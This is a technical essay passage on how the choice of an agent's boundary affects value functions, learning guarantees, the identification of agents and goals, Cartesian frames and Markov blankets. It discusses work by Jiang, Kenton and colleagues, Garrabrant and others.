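Reinforcement learning usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in a state s and the agent takes an action a. A reward r follows, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Its value is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

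v(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The function Q*(s,a) is the expected total for an agent that starts in state s, takes action a and then follows the best possible policy. We write v* for the value of that best policy. (The utility that the dynamic programming objection carried back from a distant target to the agent's actions is a one-step version of Q*.)

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, asked whether value functions such as Q* are as well defined as they look. A program that plays video games often shrinks the screen image before its neural network sees it. We can count the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. The program does the same thing either way, but the states are different, so in general Q* is different too.

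Suppose a car's camera films a traffic light that is red or green equally often, then converts the picture to grey so that the two colours look alike. The car earns 1 for stopping at red or going at green, and 0 otherwise.

| | Boundary before the conversion | Boundary after the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | red, green | grey |
| Q* for stopping | 1 at red, 0 at green | 0.5 |
| Q* for going | 0 at red, 1 at green | 0.5 |
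| v* | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of always stopping | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last row doesn't change. Jiang points out that the value of any fixed policy, averaged over the starting states, is the same at every boundary, because we can estimate it by letting the car drive and averaging its rewards. v* changes because it is the maximum over the policies a boundary allows, and the earlier boundary allows policies that use colour, which this car can't carry out.

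The change in Q* has a limit that we can calculate with the tools we already have. Let S be the state before the conversion, S′ the state after it, and R the reward that a particular action brings. If there is only one decision, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and

c = I(R;S|S′)

then Q* for that action differs between the two boundaries by at most 0.59√c on average. For the camera c is 1 bit, so the limit is 0.59, and the actual difference is 0.5. If the conversion removed only details that don't affect the reward, such as the shape of the lamp's housing, c would be zero and Q* would be the same on both sides. Over many steps the condition is stricter, because the lost detail must be irrelevant to every later reward as well.

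So in this case the values change only where the odds of the reward change, and Wentworth did not claim that a summary stays the same when relevant information is lost. His claim also requires the summary to include only information that reaches the part of the agent that chooses. This excludes the colour at both boundaries, as it excluded ultraviolet at the surface of the eye, so the value is 0.5 at each.

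### An expert who can't teach

The best strategy can change along with the values. Suppose the car first chooses between two roads. The light is red half the time on the first road and nine times in ten on the second. A car that sees only grey should take the second road and always stop, which earns 0.9 on average. An expert who sees colour earns 1 on either road, so has no reason to prefer the second. A learner that copies the expert's choice of road may therefore learn nothing about which road is better for itself.

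Jiang constructs a general version of this case, in which demonstrations of the best policy at one boundary are completely useless to a learner at a boundary that loses more information, even if the learner also considers how much reward each demonstration earned.

The problem could arise in practice when a game-playing program learns by imitating a planner that saves and restores the game's entire memory. That memory includes the state of the random-number generator, so the planner can in effect foresee every chance event. Some of its choices may make sense only with that foresight, which a program that sees only the screen doesn't have.

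Moving the boundary does change the recommended strategy here, but the two boundaries describe agents with different abilities, so it makes sense to check what the agent can use before calling a strategy optimal. The information both agents receive about distant things can still be the same abstraction at each boundary.

### A guarantee that doesn't mention the boundary

Jiang also shows that some analysis can do without a particular boundary. His main case is fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns from a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. It has a set of candidate functions, each of which predicts a total reward for every state and action. It starts with any candidate f and calculates a target for each recorded step:

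r + γ max f(s′,a′), over the actions a′ available in the next state s′

It then finds the candidate that fits these targets best by least squares, uses that candidate to calculate new targets, and repeats. At the end it chooses whichever action the last candidate rates highest.

The algorithm uses a state only to calculate f(s,a), which is the same number wherever we draw the boundary. However, the standard guarantees for the algorithm do depend on the boundary. Jiang's example has two equally likely states and one action, which earns 1 in the first state and 0 in the second. The algorithm's only candidate predicts 0.5 everywhere, which is exactly right if we merge the two states but wrong in both if we keep them apart.

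A standard guarantee for a single decision is

v ≥ v* − 2√(C(ε + ε′))

where C measures how thoroughly the data cover the possible actions, ε is the error in fitting, and ε′ is the average squared gap between Q* and the best candidate. Here C is 1 and ε is 0. With the states merged, ε′ is also 0 and the algorithm is sure to earn 0.5. With the states apart, ε′ is 0.25 and the guarantee is

0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5

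which is worthless, since no reward is negative. The algorithm and the data are identical in the two cases.

Jiang solves this by stating the assumptions in terms of averages. The usual assumption is that at least one candidate predicts the expected target correctly in every state. He requires only a candidate g whose average prediction equals the average target, for every mix of states and actions that the candidate policies could produce. A further condition ensures that least squares can find g. These conditions depend on states only through the candidates' predictions, so if they hold at one boundary, they hold at all boundaries.

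Repeating the step from f to g leads to a candidate f* that no longer changes, at least on the states the policies could reach. After k rounds, the policy that the algorithm has learned satisfies

v ≥ v(f*) − (2/(1 − γ)) · (√(Cε)/(1 − γ) + γᵏV)

where v(f*) is the value of the policy based on f*, V is the largest possible total reward, and C now measures how well the data cover the relevant mixes. In the example, the constant 0.5 meets the new conditions at both boundaries, so the algorithm is sure to earn 0.5 at both.

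The drawback is that the guarantee compares the algorithm with f*, which comes from the algorithm's own candidates, rather than with the more ambitious benchmark v*. But the data alone could never determine v*. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite record whether the candidates include Q*. If there are so many states that none appears twice, rewards decided by a coin toss look just like rewards fixed by the state. Averages don't have this problem, although checking them for every candidate and every policy is a lot of work.

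He doesn't recommend giving up analyses that depend on the boundary, because their stronger assumptions make the mathematics easier. His result is broadly consistent with the robustness claim, but it concerns the performance of a learning algorithm, not how much information crosses any layer.

### When another learner becomes part of the world

Moving the boundary can also turn somebody else's choices into part of the environment. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, studies how this affects the steps that an agent's successful attempts share.

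Take a commuter who can cross a river by a bridge or a tunnel, and a gatekeeper who decides whether the tunnel is open. We write each trip as a sequence of steps that ends at the office if the trip succeeds. A pattern u, such as "bridge, office", occurs in a trip if its steps appear in that order, possibly with others in between. Its coverage is

c(u) = P(u occurs | the trip succeeds)

For a tolerance δ, the core consists of the patterns whose coverage is at least 1 − δ and would fall below that level if we extended them in any way.

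A core exists whenever the commuter has some chance of success, because every successful trip includes "office". The core contains more than "office" if the commuter has a bottleneck, another step that every successful trip must include. The bridge is a bottleneck while the gatekeeper keeps the tunnel shut. The core needn't be a plan, though. If half the successful trips stop for coffee and then bread, and the other half for bread and then coffee, both stops are bottlenecks but the core doesn't put them in order.

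We can count the gatekeeper as part of the world by averaging over what he might do in each state. Malenfant proves that this changes neither the probabilities of the commuter's possible trips nor the expected reward, whatever policy the commuter follows. The proof requires the gatekeeper's policy to stay fixed during a trip and to depend only on the current state. If his choices depend on his memory of yesterday's queue, the state has to include that memory.

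But the gatekeeper may learn between trips, which changes the commuter's world even though the rules of the whole system stay the same. Suppose the gatekeeper starts to open the tunnel occasionally, and one successful trip in a thousand uses it. The coverage of "bridge, office" then falls to 0.999. The pattern stays in the core if the tolerance is 5%, but with zero tolerance it drops out, however rarely he opens the tunnel.

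A pattern that starts with some coverage to spare lasts for a predictable time. Let p be the original chance of success, n the largest number of moves in a trip, and m the amount of coverage the pattern can lose before leaving the core. If the gatekeeper's probabilities change by at most d from one trip to the next, the pattern stays in the core for at least mp/(nd) trips, rounded down. With a success rate of 50%, ten moves, 0.1 of coverage to spare and changes of at most 0.0001, that is

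0.1 × 0.5 / (10 × 0.0001) = 50 trips

If the gatekeeper learns half as fast, the guarantee lasts twice as long. The guarantee covers only whether successful trips still contain the pattern. The commuter may have more trouble carrying out the pattern even while the pattern's coverage stays at 100%, for example if the bridge now jams so often that most trips fail.

Malenfant confirmed the inverse relation between learning speed and lifetime in a simulated corridor with two routes, where exact calculation is possible. The evidence from partners that actually learn is much weaker. In a reanalysis of eight pairings in a foraging game, falling coverage predicted later failures with an average precision of 0.97, compared with 0.74 for falling rewards. But he switched to falling coverage only after the score he had registered in advance reached just 0.53. Larger registered tests on a control task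 and on image recognition favoured similar signals, but they didn't involve a learning partner.

Malenfant describes peer learning as moving the boundary, but it seems clearer to say that the boundary stays in place and the world beyond it changes. If a fixed gatekeeper is counted as part of the world, the commuter can still predict everything they could before, so the result doesn't conflict with the robustness claim. It shows that a description can be accurate now and need revision later, even if nobody moves the boundary.

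### What makes something an agent?

A deeper challenge is that the boundary might determine whether there is an agent at all. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. The paper argues that we can check each of these four conditions only after making a choice, and it calls the four choices together a reference frame.

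Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick shows that a boundary can be drawn in more than one place, since the stick may count as part of the person or as something the person feels. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the model includes. Attributing goals is also a problem, because we can say that a broken thermostat which always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of keeping it at 20°C, just as we can say that a rock "optimises" its own behaviour. A program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if its rule has to change.

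Abel and colleagues accept that the first condition, the choice of boundary, may seem different in kind from the others because it selects which system we are asking about. They answer that their case rests on all four conditions. Even if everybody agreed on the boundary, the other three choices would remain.

Their argument is philosophical, and they don't offer a formal definition of a frame or a proof. They argue convincingly that some choice of frame is necessary, but their examples don't establish their further claim that the choice is arbitrary. They themselves suggest that we might choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. By that standard, the goal of rolling downhill is a poor description of a rock, because gravity already predicts everything the goal does. Frame-dependence in physics also has more structure. Passengers on a train and people on the platform disagree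 about a suitcase's speed, but a simple rule converts one figure into the other, and nobody has given such a rule for agency.

### Finding agents by experiment

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a more exact account of the same dependence. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. By this definition, a rock that happens to fit a pipe and blocks the water perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

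Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and on the ice it slides the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If somebody changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that learns from repeated trials will start choosing left. Kenton and colleagues represent this by pairing every variable in the causal graph with a mechanism variable, which records how the original variable depends on its causes. One mechanism variable records the odds for the cheese, and another records the mouse's rule for choosing, which changes when the odds do.

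Two further experiments identify what is a decision and what the mouse wants. If we make the mouse's choice have no effect, the mouse stops responding to the odds for the cheese, which shows that it was responding for the sake of the consequences. If we make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position matters to it only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always choose a best response and that experimenters can change any mechanism in a way the agents can take into account.

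Wentworth names robustness to changes in the environment as a condition for agency but doesn't develop it. This test fills that gap, and it also works well when the boundary moves. Suppose we add a nerve signal between the mouse's choice and its movement. The choice still passes the test, but the signal doesn't, because the nerve's wiring stays the same when the cheese moves. If we leave the choice out of the graph, the signal passes instead. The label "decision" has moved with the boundary, but there is still one agent, and it still wants the cheese.

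Other boundary moves change whether a system counts as an agent. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat keeps behaving as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same applies to a trained program and its training. Here the larger boundary includes a second decision-maker, as it did when we drew it around Ana and Ben.

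The number of agents can also depend on how much detail we include in the graph. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action and an actor follows its advice. With all the variables in the graph, the test identifies two agents, an actor whose goal is to follow the advice and a critic whose goal is to make accurate predictions. If we leave out the critic's variables, it identifies one agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both graphs as accurate descriptions of the same system.

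*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects to a related feature of the test, which finds an agent in the mouse's graph when we include the mechanism variables and none when we omit them, although the two versions are "essentially the same causal model". The paper proposes a measure of the degree of goal-directedness that needs only the ordinary variables. The objection is fair if the mechanism variables add nothing. But as long as nobody moves the cheese, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would produce the same ordinary data as a hungry mouse that has learned to go right. To tell them apart, we need some information about what would happen if somebody moved the cheese.

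These results are compatible with the robustness claim, because Wentworth explicitly excludes moves that change which agent we are discussing. They would conflict with it only if it meant that every choice of variables yields the same agents. They do limit how useful the claim is, because we must settle which agent we mean before we can ask whether its summary stays the same after a move.

### Factors, parts and choices

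Garrabrant's distinction between parts and factors shows how many other ways there are to choose variables. Three light switches have 8 joint states. There are only 3 ways to draw a line between one switch and the other two, but there are 840 ways to write the 8 states as a product of a two-valued factor and a four-valued factor. Nearly all of these mix the switches, for instance by using "whether the first two switches match" as the two-valued factor.

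Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, go further and describe an agent without mentioning objects at all. A Cartesian frame has a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for every pair:

A × E → W

We can then move a choice across the boundary. Suppose Ana and Ben are a single agent with four possible meals, facing an environment with two kinds of weather. The frame is a table with a row for each meal and a column for each kind of weather. If we count Ben's choice as part of the environment instead, the table has two rows for Ana's order and four columns for the combinations of Ben's choice and the weather. The eight combinations of row and column still lead to the same eight worlds. Only the agent's powers have changed, because it now chooses between two options instead of four.

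Some changes in this framework don't correspond to any change in how the world is divided into parts. If Ana promises never to order soup, the agent after the promise has fewer options than the agent before it. Nothing physical has crossed the boundary between Ana and her environment, and a list of the atoms inside her wouldn't show the difference.

The framework also has a form of summary. In one example, an agent can choose whether to ask for chocolate. If it doesn't ask, or if there is no chocolate, it gets an apple or an orange. The environment has four states, depending on which fruit there is and whether there is chocolate. Suppose we record only how much the agent enjoys the snack, and it likes both fruits equally. The columns for apples and oranges become identical, so we can merge them, leaving two states. As with Jiang's camera, we can drop a distinction without affecting the decision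 if nothing the agent values depends on it.

Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work, so their framework can't measure how much information is lost when the boundary moves. It neither supports nor contradicts the Telephone Theorem.

### Are Markov blankets real edges?

We might not have to choose an agent's boundary if nature supplied one. Many followers of the neuroscientist Karl Friston think nature does something like this. His free energy principle uses Markov blankets to describe things that keep themselves separate from their surroundings, and it treats the inside of a blanket as if it held beliefs about the outside.

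The best-known criticism is *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg and colleagues. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) explain in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that it distinguishes two meanings of "Markov blanket". A "Pearl blanket" is a tool for working with a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. Bruineberg and colleagues warn against using Pearl blankets to draw conclusions about Friston blankets.

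Seth and colleagues accept the warning but think a sharp division goes too far and prefer a continuum. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, questions the distinction itself. Wentworth's argument needs only the modest version, because a set of variables can be a cut whether or not it counts as a real edge. But the model's independence claims must be accurate, or the odds calculated from them will be wrong.

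*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) makes a separate criticism, of an argument that the inside of a blanket performs inference about the outside. It finds that three of the argument's six steps fail, and that two definitions of a blanket in the literature are independent of each other. It exempts some later versions of the principle, which make a different claim. The critique implies that drawing a boundary around something doesn't by itself make it an agent.

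There is also disagreement about how common blankets are. Friston's early work assumed that a blanket arises, under some conditions, when the inside and the outside have no direct connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions this for systems with a continuing flow through them. A simple case shows the difficulty. Every second, a membrane takes a new random value, 0 or 1, while the inside and the outside each copy the membrane's previous value. They interact only through the membrane. Yet at any moment they match each other exactly, and the membrane's present value gives no clue to what they are:

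I(inside; outside | membrane now) = 1 bit

The membrane's whole history is therefore a Markov blanket, but its state at a single moment is not. This is why, when influence runs in both directions, the cuts in the Telephone Theorem have to cover a period of time.

Defenders reply that small examples are misleading. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) argues that blankets are rare in small systems but ubiquitous in large ones, which include most physical systems. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that the probability of finding a blanket between parts of a system approaches 1 as the number of dimensions grows. The proof uses "soft" blankets, which separate the inside from the outside only approximately, so anyone who uses one as a boundary still has to measure how much dependence remains between the two sides.

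If blankets are everywhere, it is harder to use them to find the one true edge of an agent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports the objection that many interesting systems seem to have many blankets, and that the idea fits badly with things that exchange matter with their surroundings. It responds by letting a blanket move and change its material over time, which suits a candle flame, whose gas is continually replaced. This helps us follow an object once we have picked it out, but a flame still has many possible surfaces around it. That suits Wentworth's purposes, because he needs many nested cuts and none of them has to be special.
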